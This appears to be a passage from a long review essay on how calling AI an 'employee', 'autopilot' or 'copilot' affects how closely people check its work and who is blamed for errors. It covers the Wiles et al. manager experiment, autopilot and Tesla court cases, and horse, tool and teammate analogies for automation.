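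The null result for managers as a whole is compatible with a fall in accuracy of up to about 0.04, or 8 per cent of the tool group's score, but not with a much larger one. The effect might have been bigger if the labels had made a stronger impression. Afterwards, about one in four of the tool group and about one in nine of the AI employee group could not correctly say who or what had drafted the documents.

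Among managers whose firms put AI on the organisation chart, F1 fell by 16 per cent. The paper's abstract calls this a fall in "error catching", which is slightly loose because F1 also counts false alarms. The share of errors caught fell by about 19 per cent, from 37 to 30 per cent.

The experiment measured what managers found but did not measure how hard they looked. Someone who reads less of a document will usually flag fewer passages, but there is no obvious reason why a larger share of those flags should be wrong. In this subgroup, precision (the share of flags that were correct) also fell, from 0.70 to about 0.62. This hints that these managers read less of the document and also judged what they read less well, although the difference in precision between the two kinds of firm could easily be due to chance.

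### Whose mistake is it?

Wiles and colleagues explain the result by how responsible managers feel for the work. Managers think of a tool's output as their own work, so they expect to verify it before they sign it, as they would a spreadsheet. If an employee produced it, they are supervising someone else's work, and its mistakes seem to belong to the employee. Psychologists have found that people scrutinise information more carefully when they expect others to evaluate their judgement, so a manager who feels less answerable for a document has less reason to read it closely.

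In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles imagines calling a spreadsheet Steve. She suggests that you might eventually become convinced Steve had made a mistake, when you had made it yourself while using the spreadsheet. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that people in one manager's organisation already talk this way about an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, they ask why Kevin made a mistake.

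With a human employee, this division of responsibility mostly works. The employee knows that careless drafts can keep him from being promoted, so he checks the document before the manager sees it. A firm can't discipline Kevin, the AI. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that nobody was going to give the AI a low performance review or withhold its bonus, but that a mistake was still "not on you as a human". The manager feels that responsibility has moved to the AI, but the firm can still hold only people responsible, a gap that Wiles and colleagues call an accountability wedge.

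If the explanation is right, the word "employee" alone should not make managers careless, because a human employee can be held responsible for mistakes. This fits the results, in which managers at firms with AI on the org chart scored about 0.49 when they thought a human had written the documents, 0.44 when they thought an AI tool had, and 0.37 when they thought an AI employee had. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat AI employees as a separate category.

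They support this conclusion with a separate table that uses the human label as its baseline, but the table adds less than it appears to. It comes from the same regression as the main results, with a different reference group, so its estimates of how the label's effect differs between the two kinds of firm are identical. That regression also assumes that working at a firm with AI on the chart has the same effect on managers who read the tool label as on those who read the human label. The 0.49 comes from an estimate that drops this assumption for the human label, so it is better evidence.

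The experiment doesn't establish that a weaker sense of responsibility caused the poorer checking. Managers divided up the responsibility after they had reviewed the documents, so someone who had rushed the review might have been glad to assign some of the blame to ALEX-3. Another possible explanation, which Wiles mentioned to HCAMag, is that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. Managers at firms with AI on the org chart may also have worked with such agents for months and found them reliable, in which case they would check less for the same reason that drivers do after weeks of faultless automated steering.

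### Passing the work on

The increase in requests for further review looks like buck-passing. Wiles describes it as managers "kicking it down the road", and in the paper's newest version she and her colleagues call it a "hot potato effect". But the rules of the experiment also allow a more charitable interpretation.

Nearly everyone asked for a second review when it was free, so Wiles and colleagues also asked a version of the question with stakes. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers from firms with AI on the chart caught only 30 to 37 per cent on average, so requesting a review was probably the right choice for most of them. Among these managers, the AI employee label raised the share whose choice matched their performance by about 17 percentage points. They may have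 known that they had checked badly. Or they may just have asked more often, which would improve the match without any insight, because most managers had missed more than half the errors.

Extra reviews could also make up for much of the drop in errors caught. Suppose a second reviewer finds 37 per cent of the errors left in the documents they receive. With the tool label, the first manager catches 37 errors out of 100 and sends half of the documents to the second reviewer, so together they catch about 49. With the employee label, the first manager catches 30 but sends on 72 per cent of the documents, and the total is again about 49. The firm ends up with equally good documents but pays for 44 per cent more second reviews.

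This calculation overstates how many errors the second reviewer would catch, because that reviewer would tend to miss the same difficult errors as the first. The second reviewer would also presumably be told that an AI employee wrote the draft, and might feel no more responsible for it than the first did. Still, the calculation shows that a firm should count the errors that remain at the end of the whole process before deciding that the label has made its work worse.

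### How far to trust the subgroup

Subgroup results deserve suspicion because researchers can divide a sample in many ways, and at least one will usually produce a significant effect by chance. This result is more credible because Wiles and colleagues asked about organisation charts in the first survey, so the labels in the experiment could not have influenced the answers. They also had a reason to expect the difference, since a story about an AI on an organisation chart is more believable to someone who has seen one. Dividing the managers by daily AI use, by firm size or by whether they worked in technology did not produce the same pattern.

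The statistical evidence is moderate. If 23 per cent of the final sample came from firms with AI on the chart, the subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The estimated difference in the label's effect on F1 between the two kinds of firm was 0.084, with a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.16. The paper tests 24 outcomes for such a difference. Four reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. But these four amount to two findings, because two measure accuracy and two concern requests for review. The finding on requests is stronger and would nearly pass a strict correction for 24 tests. The shift in responsibility, which the explanation depends on, doesn't reach the threshold on this comparison.

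Outsiders can't tell whether Wiles and colleagues planned to look at this subgroup, because their analysis plan isn't public. They registered the study on 6 January 2026, three days before the experiment started. The public entry, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the three labels, the outcomes and an expected sample of about 790, close to the final 813. It doesn't mention organisation charts, but the analysis plan it refers to may well include the subgroup. Wiles and colleagues call the comparison their primary test of whether the label works differently for different people, but they don't say that they registered it as such.

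It is also unclear what the question about organisation charts measured. Managers who answered yes were more likely to say that their firm presents AI as a tool (76 per cent against 56), as a teammate (51 against 24) and as a way to speed up careers (51 against 27). They were also twice as likely to say that their firm discourages the use of AI (18 against 9). Large firms may send all these messages at once, but some of these managers may have ticked yes to most questions without reading them carefully. Careless reading could help explain why this subgroup scored lower with the tool label, but it would not explain why the employee label lowered their score further.

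The subgroup result looks more likely to be real than not, but its size is very uncertain. A second experiment could recruit only managers from firms with AI on the organization chart and give the tool and the AI employee the same history. With 800 of these managers instead of about 190, it would measure the effect roughly twice as precisely.

### Why the press gives different figures

Many people know this study for its 18 per cent figure, which applies only to a subgroup of managers. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which announces a Harvard Business Review article by the firm's researchers, reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 found 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. It doesn't mention the subgroup or the null result for managers as a whole. O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), in MIT Technology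 Review, gives the same 18 per cent and the 44 per cent increase in requests as if both applied to all the managers.

The number also varies. HCAMag, which describes a version of the paper from July, gives 16 per cent and correctly limits it to the subgroup. HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese report on the newest version, gives 17 per cent for the subgroup and adds that there was no significant effect overall. The sample in that version is still 813 managers, so the differences probably come from the choice of measure and from revisions to the analysis. In the March version, F1 fell by 16 per cent and the share of errors caught fell by 19 per cent, so 18 is close to both, and omitting the subgroup is a much more serious error than being off by a point or two.

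Some accounts also change the comparison. Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026) reports that managers missed errors in an AI employee's documents, while others caught the same errors when they thought a human had written the documents. Krass writes that managers inspected a human's work most carefully. Average accuracy across the whole sample was about 0.48 under all three labels, so neither statement is true of managers in general.

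BCG's publicity overstates the evidence most when it discusses morale. *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) reports that managers were 13 per cent more likely to feel uncertain about their professional identity when their leaders framed AI as people. In a summary for BCG's institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues list the erosion of "professional identity and trust" among the findings of a randomised experiment. In the March version of the paper, however, those results are correlations from the initial survey. Firms that call AI a teammate may also be the ones replacing staff with it, which would unsettle people whatever the firms called it. Participants in the randomised part of the study were asked about job security, and the label had no significant effect on their answers.

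### What a firm gains from the label

Leaders who call an AI an employee usually hope it will seem less foreign and staff will use it more. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) argues for treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, partly because he expects this to improve adoption, but he reports no experiment.

Wiles and colleagues found that the AI employee label did not significantly change managers' wish to adopt AI, their excitement about it or their willingness to spend time learning it. However, about 90 per cent of the tool group already wanted to adopt it, so the label had little room to increase that share. A reluctant workforce might respond differently. The label did make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, by about 11 percentage points, though this result, like the others,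 is a measure of opinion.

Fuller and Wiles disagree less than the headlines suggest. Fuller wants humans to remain responsible for oversight and risk. Wiles and colleagues recommend that every agent have a named human owner who answers for its work, that firms set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and that first reviewers check carefully instead of relying on a second review. A firm could follow all these recommendations and still call the program a tool. Nobody in the experiment read that they would personally answer for ALEX-3's mistakes, so the results don't show whether naming an owner would restore the lost accuracy, though it should if Wiles's explanation is right.

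### The toddler and the executive

An earlier set of experiments gives better evidence about adoption. Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people plan a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris with what they believed was an AI system. Participants had to ask about the options and choose a package. A hidden human typed the replies, so the "AI" performed at a human level throughout. Before the conversation, each participant read a metaphor describing the system. The operators did not know which metaphor the participant had read, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour to it.

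The metaphors varied in warmth and competence, two qualities that psychologists consider central to how people judge each other. A toddler, for example, is warm but not competent, and a shrewd executive is the reverse.

Khadpe and colleagues set out two theories that make opposite predictions about how an impressive description of a system affects people's opinion of it. Assimilation theory predicts that their opinion will improve, because people see what they expect to see. Contrast theory predicts that it will get worse, because people judge the gap between what they expected and what they got.

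The results for competence fitted contrast theory. People who had read a metaphor implying low competence found the system more usable and were keener to adopt it and cooperate with it than people who had read one implying high competence. In a second experiment with more metaphors, people's intention to adopt the system fell rapidly as the implied competence rose. The results for warmth fitted assimilation theory, as people who expected a warm system judged it more favourably and talked to it for longer.

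The result for competence makes sense if users judge a system against what they expected. Someone who expects a toddler is delighted by a sensible comparison of Berlin and Paris, while someone who expects a shrewd executive considers the same comparison the minimum and may hold a slow reply against the system. Warmth may work differently because it is harder to check. A user can see whether the system found a flight in the right week, but whether "Happy to help!" is friendly or merely polite depends a good deal on what the user already believes.

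In a third experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, potential users preferred to try systems that sounded more competent and warmer. A company therefore faces a trade-off, because the description that attracts users also makes them harder to please. For example, if a grand name persuades 300 people to try a product and a fifth stay, the company keeps 60 users. If a modest name persuades only 150 but half stay, it keeps 75. With slightly different numbers, the company would keep more users with the grand name. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a company might attract people with a competent image and then quickly replace it with a humbler one.

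The experiments recorded first impressions from a single conversation in 2020. They measured opinions, including whether participants would adopt the system, and, in the case of warmth, how long people kept talking. They didn't measure long-term use. They also didn't test supervision, since participants had no planted errors to find.

Contrast makes users more critical of a system with a grand title only when they notice that it has fallen short, so the title doesn't reliably protect them. On the travel task, they could see each reply and judge it at once. A manager who misses an error in ALEX-3's budget isn't disappointed, because as far as she knows the budget is fine. So users may stay impressed by a title for months in a finance department, much longer than in a chat about holidays.

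### Feeling sure and finding the error

People's opinions of how well they check an AI's work are also unreliable when the AI's label stays the same. *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw the work of AI agents, and distinguished how well they thought they were overseeing it, what they did, and whether they caught the defects. It reports that participants' confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

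The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they sometimes misread the evidence they had, and they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The programmer who tested her shop's returns rule only on a same-day delivery made the same mistake.

An experiment that asks people only how much they trust a "teammate" could therefore easily miss a change in how well they supervise it. In Wiles and colleagues' study, for example, the AI employee label lowered accuracy by 16 per cent among managers from firms with AI on the chart, but there was no clear sign that it changed how confident they felt about signing off the documents. Counting people's checks would be somewhat better than asking about confidence, but the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* would have looked diligent by that measure. Some of them started to look more closely when an agent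 failed visibly, though this did not always last.

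## Who is blamed when the assigned role and the real control come apart?

When a supervisor misses an error and somebody gets hurt, investigators, reporters and courts have to decide who is to blame. This is simplest when one person had both control and responsibility. Automation can separate the two, because a machine can take over the work but can't be held responsible for the result.

*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) argues that regulators, courts and investigators in American aviation mostly kept responsibility for accidents with pilots and their airlines, rather than shifting more of it to the designers of automated equipment. Yet mid-century journalists tended to describe autopilots as replacements for pilots rather than as their tools. When a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under fully automatic control in 1947, Time magazine credited its electronics,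 nicknamed "the Brain", and reported that most of the crew had little to do and played cards or read books.

### Autopilots in court

On 18 July 1947, an army fighter on autopilot flew into a small plane over Wauseon, Ohio, killing both people in the small plane. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds and never saw the other aircraft. At 220 miles an hour, the fighter covered about nine-tenths of a mile in that time, so even his own account left long gaps between looks. He didn't know he had hit the plane until he was back at his base. *Brouse v. United States* (Freed, 1949) held that anyone in charge of a plane under "robot control" has an "unavoidable" duty to keep a proper lookout constantly. The judge found that the pilot had not done so and ordered the government to pay just under $20,000.

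The ruling is easy to accept because the autopilot had taken over holding the plane on course, but not looking for other aircraft. The pilot could still watch for them, and had more time to do so than if he had been flying by hand.

The later cases that Elish and Hwang describe are more varied.

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta (1962) | A passenger plane hit a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident with an unguarded switch | The autopilot's maker won because its manual warned about the switch |
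| Nelson v. American Airlines (1968) | An autopilot malfunction caused a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger | The jury cleared the airline, but an appeals court reversed this because the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable |
| Klein v. United States (1975) | A small plane crashed while landing in the turbulent wake of a jet | The court blamed the pilot for not using his autopilot |
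| Federal Insurance v. Piper Aircraft | An autopilot caused a malfunction at the point where it needed to disengage | An appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's maker |

The pilot who lost in Klein was flying by hand, so his case isn't an example of someone still being blamed after giving up control. In Nelson and Piper, where the autopilot malfunctioned, the courts ruled against an airline and a manufacturer. Elish and Hwang themselves call the early cases mixed. Their claim holds better for the companies that make autopilots. Aviation lawyers told them that plaintiffs now very rarely win against these companies, and a crash usually destroys most of the evidence.

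Accident investigations provide some support too. In 1934, both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after takeoff. The official cause was pilot error, because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. But the fuel gauge didn't work properly, and the pilot's supervisors had never established how much fuel the aircraft used. US investigators also attributed most airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 to the crew, while automation was steadily increasing. However, more reliable equipment would itself raise the share of accidents attributed to crews.

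The law professor Ryan Calo noticed a similar tendency in court cases about robots. He says in Stanford CIS's *The First ‘Robotic' Car Crash Happened in 1947* that courts tend to blame a person who could have intervened.

### The moral crumple zone

Four years later, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern. A moral crumple zone arises when people wrongly hold "a human actor who had limited control" responsible for what an automated or autonomous system did. The term is an analogy to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

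Her argument starts with a company that automates most of a job but keeps a person in it under the old title. A captain still has final authority in law, and a driver still counts as the driver, but much of the real control has moved to software and the people who designed it. The person with the title mostly waits to take over in an emergency, which people do badly. After an accident, it is usually easy to find something this person did wrong in the last few minutes. The engineers, managers and regulators who decided what the person would see, and how much time there would be to react, are further removed from the accident.

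Certification standards can also shift blame to the pilot. US guidance for small aircraft requires an autopilot to leave the pilot three seconds to start correcting a malfunction he has recognised, or one second during manoeuvres and approaches. If he needs longer, the autopilot has still met its standard, so he appears to be at fault. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these times.

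Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Press reports blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The technicians' only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain. The public heard about the problem only after months of inquiry.

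She therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly right after a well-publicised accident. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. About a week later, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators did not report until May that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the automatic braking was off.

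### Air France 447

Elish's main example from aviation is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot, which needs that measurement, disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled.

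A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall. But the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm. Neither pilot could feel through the control sticks what the other was doing, and at one stage one pushed while the other pulled. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

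French investigators described a combination of causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew, the pilots' training and their response. According to Elish, American news outlets mostly put the pilots in the headline. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes. Airbus had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

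These examples support Elish's point about press coverage, but they fit the "limited control" in her definition less well. Once the autopilot had disconnected, the pilots had more direct control of the aircraft than before. Elish writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to solve a relatively simple problem. They seem to have lacked practice in flying by hand and a clear picture of what the aircraft was doing. Both can reasonably be counted as part of control, since someone who can move the controls but can't tell what is happening can't do much with them. On that reading, the airline that trained the pilots and the company that designed the warning share the blame with the pilots.

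The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Elish's other main case, is a better fit. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed there was too much water. No instrument showed them the level directly, and the tank they inferred it from stayed full throughout the accident, which misled them. In a front-page headline less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error.

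### Why keep a human responsible?

Even if one accepts all of this, one may still want the law to hold pilots or drivers responsible, because a clear duty gives them a reason to watch. In 1969 a New Jersey driver, Milton Packin, appealed a speeding ticket, arguing that his cruise control had been driving. As Elish and Hwang report, the court ruled that a driver can't escape his legal duties by delegating a task to a mechanical device. If Packin had won, any driver could have escaped a speeding ticket by using cruise control.

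A victim also needs someone to make a claim against. If forty engineers each contributed a little to a bad design, and the operator could blame the design, perhaps nobody would be held responsible. Elish grants that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice.

However, a duty can only motivate people to do what they are able to do. Packin could look at his speedometer and brake, but the airline pilots in Casner and Schooler's monitoring experiment missed a quarter of their callouts even though they knew their duty. Harsher penalties might have helped, but probably not much.

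The law can also name one responsible person without excusing everyone else. Elish and Hwang want manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to be liable when a car behaves contrary to its user's expectations, even if it worked as designed. A manufacturer would be exempt if it had explained to the user how the car makes decisions and when to intervene. Elish and Hwang point out that manufacturers have the data on how their systems perform and can change a design most cheaply. Under this rule, a carmaker whose name for a system raised false expectations would have a financial reason to correct them.

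### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical accidents in which a car with a primary and a secondary driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. But when a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, people blamed the machine less, which is roughly what Elish would predict.

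Judges showed the opposite tendency in an experiment reported in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022). In it, 967 American trial judges read about an accident caused by either a self-driving car or a human driver, with everything else the same. Judges who decided on fault assigned more responsibility to the self-driving car than to the human driver. Judges who decided on damages awarded more compensation for the same injury when a self-driving car had caused it. Compensation is supposed to depend on how badly the victim was hurt, so the second result suggests a general suspicion of the technology.

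The two results are compatible. The cars in Awad and colleagues' study had a human who could be blamed, while the judges compared a car that drove itself with one that a human drove. People may distrust machines in general and still blame the human first when one is behind the wheel. If so, a company that keeps a person in the loop reduces its own share of the blame, even if that person can't do anything useful.

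Neither experiment tested whether a system's name changes who is blamed. The closest evidence is a weak sign in Wiles and colleagues' study that some managers assigned more responsibility to an AI "employee" than to an AI tool.

### Benavides v. Tesla

After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he crashed. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out which facts about the crash the two sides agreed on and which they disputed.

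Autopilot's maximum speed on this kind of road was 45 miles an hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62, and the car continued to steer. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a visual alert that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign, and a Chevrolet Tahoe was parked on the far side. The Tesla detected the sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not use its emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

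McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had been watching the road. At his speed, covering that distance took about 11 seconds.

McGee also testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that he, not the car, was responsible for reacting to stop signs. Yet he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Like most of Singer and Jenness's AutonoDrive group, he knew the rule but overestimated the car. Lawyers for the Benavides family asked him on the stand whether he would have reached for his phone in any other car. "I don't believe so," he answered, according to Value the Markets' *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question*. His answer is weak evidence because it is a guess about himself and makes him look better. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that he might have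 been distracted without Autopilot.

The plaintiffs' lawyers also criticised the name "Autopilot". According to Fortune (2025), they said that other carmakers used terms such as "driver assist" and "copilot" to stop drivers from relying too much on the technology. But one of their own experts, Mary Cummings, told the jury that McGee had thought of the car as his copilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). If she described his thinking correctly, "copilot" might have been no safer as a name, because a human copilot would have warned him well before the junction and he could have expected the same of the car.

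The strongest evidence against Tesla was what it let McGee do. Its manual said the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on the road where he crashed. If a driver ignored enough warnings, the car locked him out of Autopilot (a "strikeout"), but he could turn it back on by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash. Tesla's systems recorded this, but the company did nothing further to restrict him.

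In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Tesla has to pay only its own share of the compensation. The jury valued Angulo's injuries at $70 million, so Tesla owes him $23.1 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the other amounts as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The jury gave the driver twice as much of the blame as Tesla, which is easy to miss when Tesla's total is about $243 million.

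Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It also argued that its design was normal for the time, since only one other model restricted its system to mapped roads and only four used a camera to monitor the driver's attention. These counts show that Tesla's design was not unusual, but also that alternatives already existed.

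The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (The Daily Record, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In a brief supporting Tesla, a manufacturers' association argued that the verdict punishes carmakers for their customers' recklessness (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, and news outlets had reported no decision by early December.

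### Is the verdict a counterexample?

McGee was a poor candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone, so Benavides is not a clear counterexample to the concept. He had his foot on the accelerator, his hands on the wheel and an unobstructed view. The two sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. Tesla had decided months earlier where Autopilot would work and how easily a driver could switch it back on after a strikeout. Assigning two-thirds of the blame to McGee and one-third to Tesla seems fairly reasonable given what each controlled.

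The verdict counts against Elish and Hwang's 2015 prediction that liability for driverless cars would stay with the person overseeing the car whenever it performed exactly as designed. Tesla says its emergency braking performed as designed, since it was meant only for vehicles ahead in the same lane, but the jury held the company partly liable. However, this is one verdict about a car that still needed a driver, and the appeals court may overturn it.

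The trial also came more than six years after the crash, when the jury could hear from experts and examine the car's data. It doesn't really test Elish's argument, because she expects blame to fall on the operator mostly in the first days and weeks, and her article is about public perceptions, particularly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

The result also depended on who was hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, and that in most states a driver found 67 per cent responsible would recover nothing from the company. Suppose McGee had instead hit a concrete wall and suffered injuries worth $70 million. If the jury still found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, the company would owe him nothing in most states, although it would owe a bystander with the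 same injuries $23.1 million.

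## Would a different role analogy work better?

Users can't reliably tell from "Autopilot" or "copilot" what they have to watch. Researchers have proposed several other roles for machines. Some compare a car to a horse, which its rider can guide closely or leave to find the path. Others want people to think of AI as a tool, or as a teammate that needn't resemble a human one. Another proposal reverses the usual arrangement, so that the person does the work and the machine watches.

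| | Horse and rider | Tool | Teammate | Machine as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Both, at the same time | The person, using the tool | Each does part of the work | The person |
| Who watches? | Each feels what the other is doing | The person | Each watches the other | The machine |
| Who can overrule whom? | The rider, though a horse can refuse | The person | Whoever leads the team | Usually the person, but some machines can step in |
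| Who answers for the result? | The rider | The person | The people on the team, though the word suggests that the machine shares the blame | The person |

### Horse and rider

In a 2003 NASA report, *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues ask the reader to imagine cycling through a crowded park, late for an appointment. You keep having to stop because you can't read your map and steer around people at the same time. Then you see a policeman on a horse, moving quickly through the same crowd while he looks around. The horse avoids obstacles by itself, and the policeman can feel what it is doing through the saddle and reins.

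A rider can direct a horse closely on a tight rein, or loosen the rein and let the horse choose its own path while still being able to feel and correct its movements. In a vehicle, a motorised joystick or steering wheel could serve as the reins. If a car misreads a lane marking and starts to steer left, the driver feels the wheel turn and can hold it straight without switching anything off. On China Airlines 006, the control wheel also turned, but the captain didn't feel it because his hands weren't on it.

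Engineers call this shared control, because the person and the machine steer at the same time. Under traded control they take turns, as a pilot and an ordinary autopilot do.

Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, tested the idea on ten drivers in a simulator. On the loose rein, a motorised stick did most of the steering, but drivers had to add a little force in bends. In a fully automated mode, they could let go. At the end of each driver's last run, the automation failed in a bend and a sound alerted the driver. All five drivers in the fully automated mode left the road, while all five on the loose rein stayed on it, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane.

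Five of the ten drivers left the road, and chance would produce a split this clean less than 1 per cent of the time. Flemisch and colleagues still call the data preliminary, and it isn't clear how much of the result is due to the horse analogy. The drivers who left the road were free to take their hands off the stick, so the trial may mostly show that holding the controls helps. It also compared designs rather than descriptions, so it can't show what people would expect of a car if they were told it was like a horse.

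de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, turned ten years of classroom debates on the subject into an article in which they take different sides. Abbink argues for shared control as long as drivers remain responsible for what the car does. They can feel the automation reach its limits, and they keep practising. De Winter replies that the benefits are small. In one simulator study, help from the steering wheel brought drivers from an average of 8.7 centimetres off the centre of a narrow lane to 7.4. But they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106.

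De Winter's best evidence is a simulator experiment on swerving to avoid a pedestrian. From its results he estimates what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. Full automation would cause 10 collisions, shared control with strong steering forces 55, and shared control with weak forces 228, because drivers who can correct the automation's mistakes can also override it when it steers correctly.

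This is consistent with the 2008 trial, where the automation failed and the drivers had to rescue the car. In most of de Winter's imagined emergencies, the automation is right and the driver interferes. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the driver or the automation is more likely to be wrong, and this changes with the road. Petermeijer, who settles the debate, therefore recommends traded control for simple, structured settings such as motorways, provided the car can bring itself to safety. He prefers shared control where the road is more complicated and the system's limits are harder to define. He also cites a test-track study in which a car steered itself uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers preferred the version they could correct without switching it off, even though the wheel pushed back.

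Some cars already share the steering with the driver. For *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of Level 2 systems. Ford's and Nissan's systems kept working while the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla's and General Motors' systems switched off their steering. The owners watched videos filmed from a car like their own and said what they would do. On an empty road, the two groups were about equally likely to say they would keep their hands on the wheel. When the car had to pass a pickup truck that was hugging the lane line or weaving, owners of the shared systems were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

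Each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that didn't, which makes the comparison fairer. But people chose their own cars, and they may not do what they say they would. Most owners of each of the four makes in the survey also thought their system kept steering when the driver steered, so most Tesla and General Motors owners were wrong about a car they drove every week. This mistake is dangerous, because many Autopilot crashes happened after a driver had accidentally switched off the steering.

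The horse analogy is useful to designers because it suggests letting the driver feel what the car is doing, which is close to what Norman wanted from autopilots. It could be harmful as a message to drivers. The policeman in the park can look away because horses don't run into trees, and Flemisch and colleagues hoped that drivers of their future vehicle could likewise read a map or enjoy the scenery, but a Level 2 driver must do neither. Unlike a horse, which has its own reasons not to hit a tree, a car avoids only what its designers built it to avoid. Flemisch and colleagues also noted that riding a real horse takes vigilance and substantial training, which people who have never ridden may not think of.

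### Tool or teammate?

People have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a computer should be a colleague or an instrument. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the disagreement to two American computing pioneers. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider hoped that people would think with a computer as they do with a colleague whose abilities supplement their own. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart described computers as part of a system that extends what a person can do.

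The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known defender of the tool analogy today. He wants designers to talk about "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices" instead of autonomous teammates. A tele-operated device is one that a person controls from a distance. He objects to "teammate" mainly because the word blurs responsibility, which only people can take, and because it encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they could be using what computers do better.

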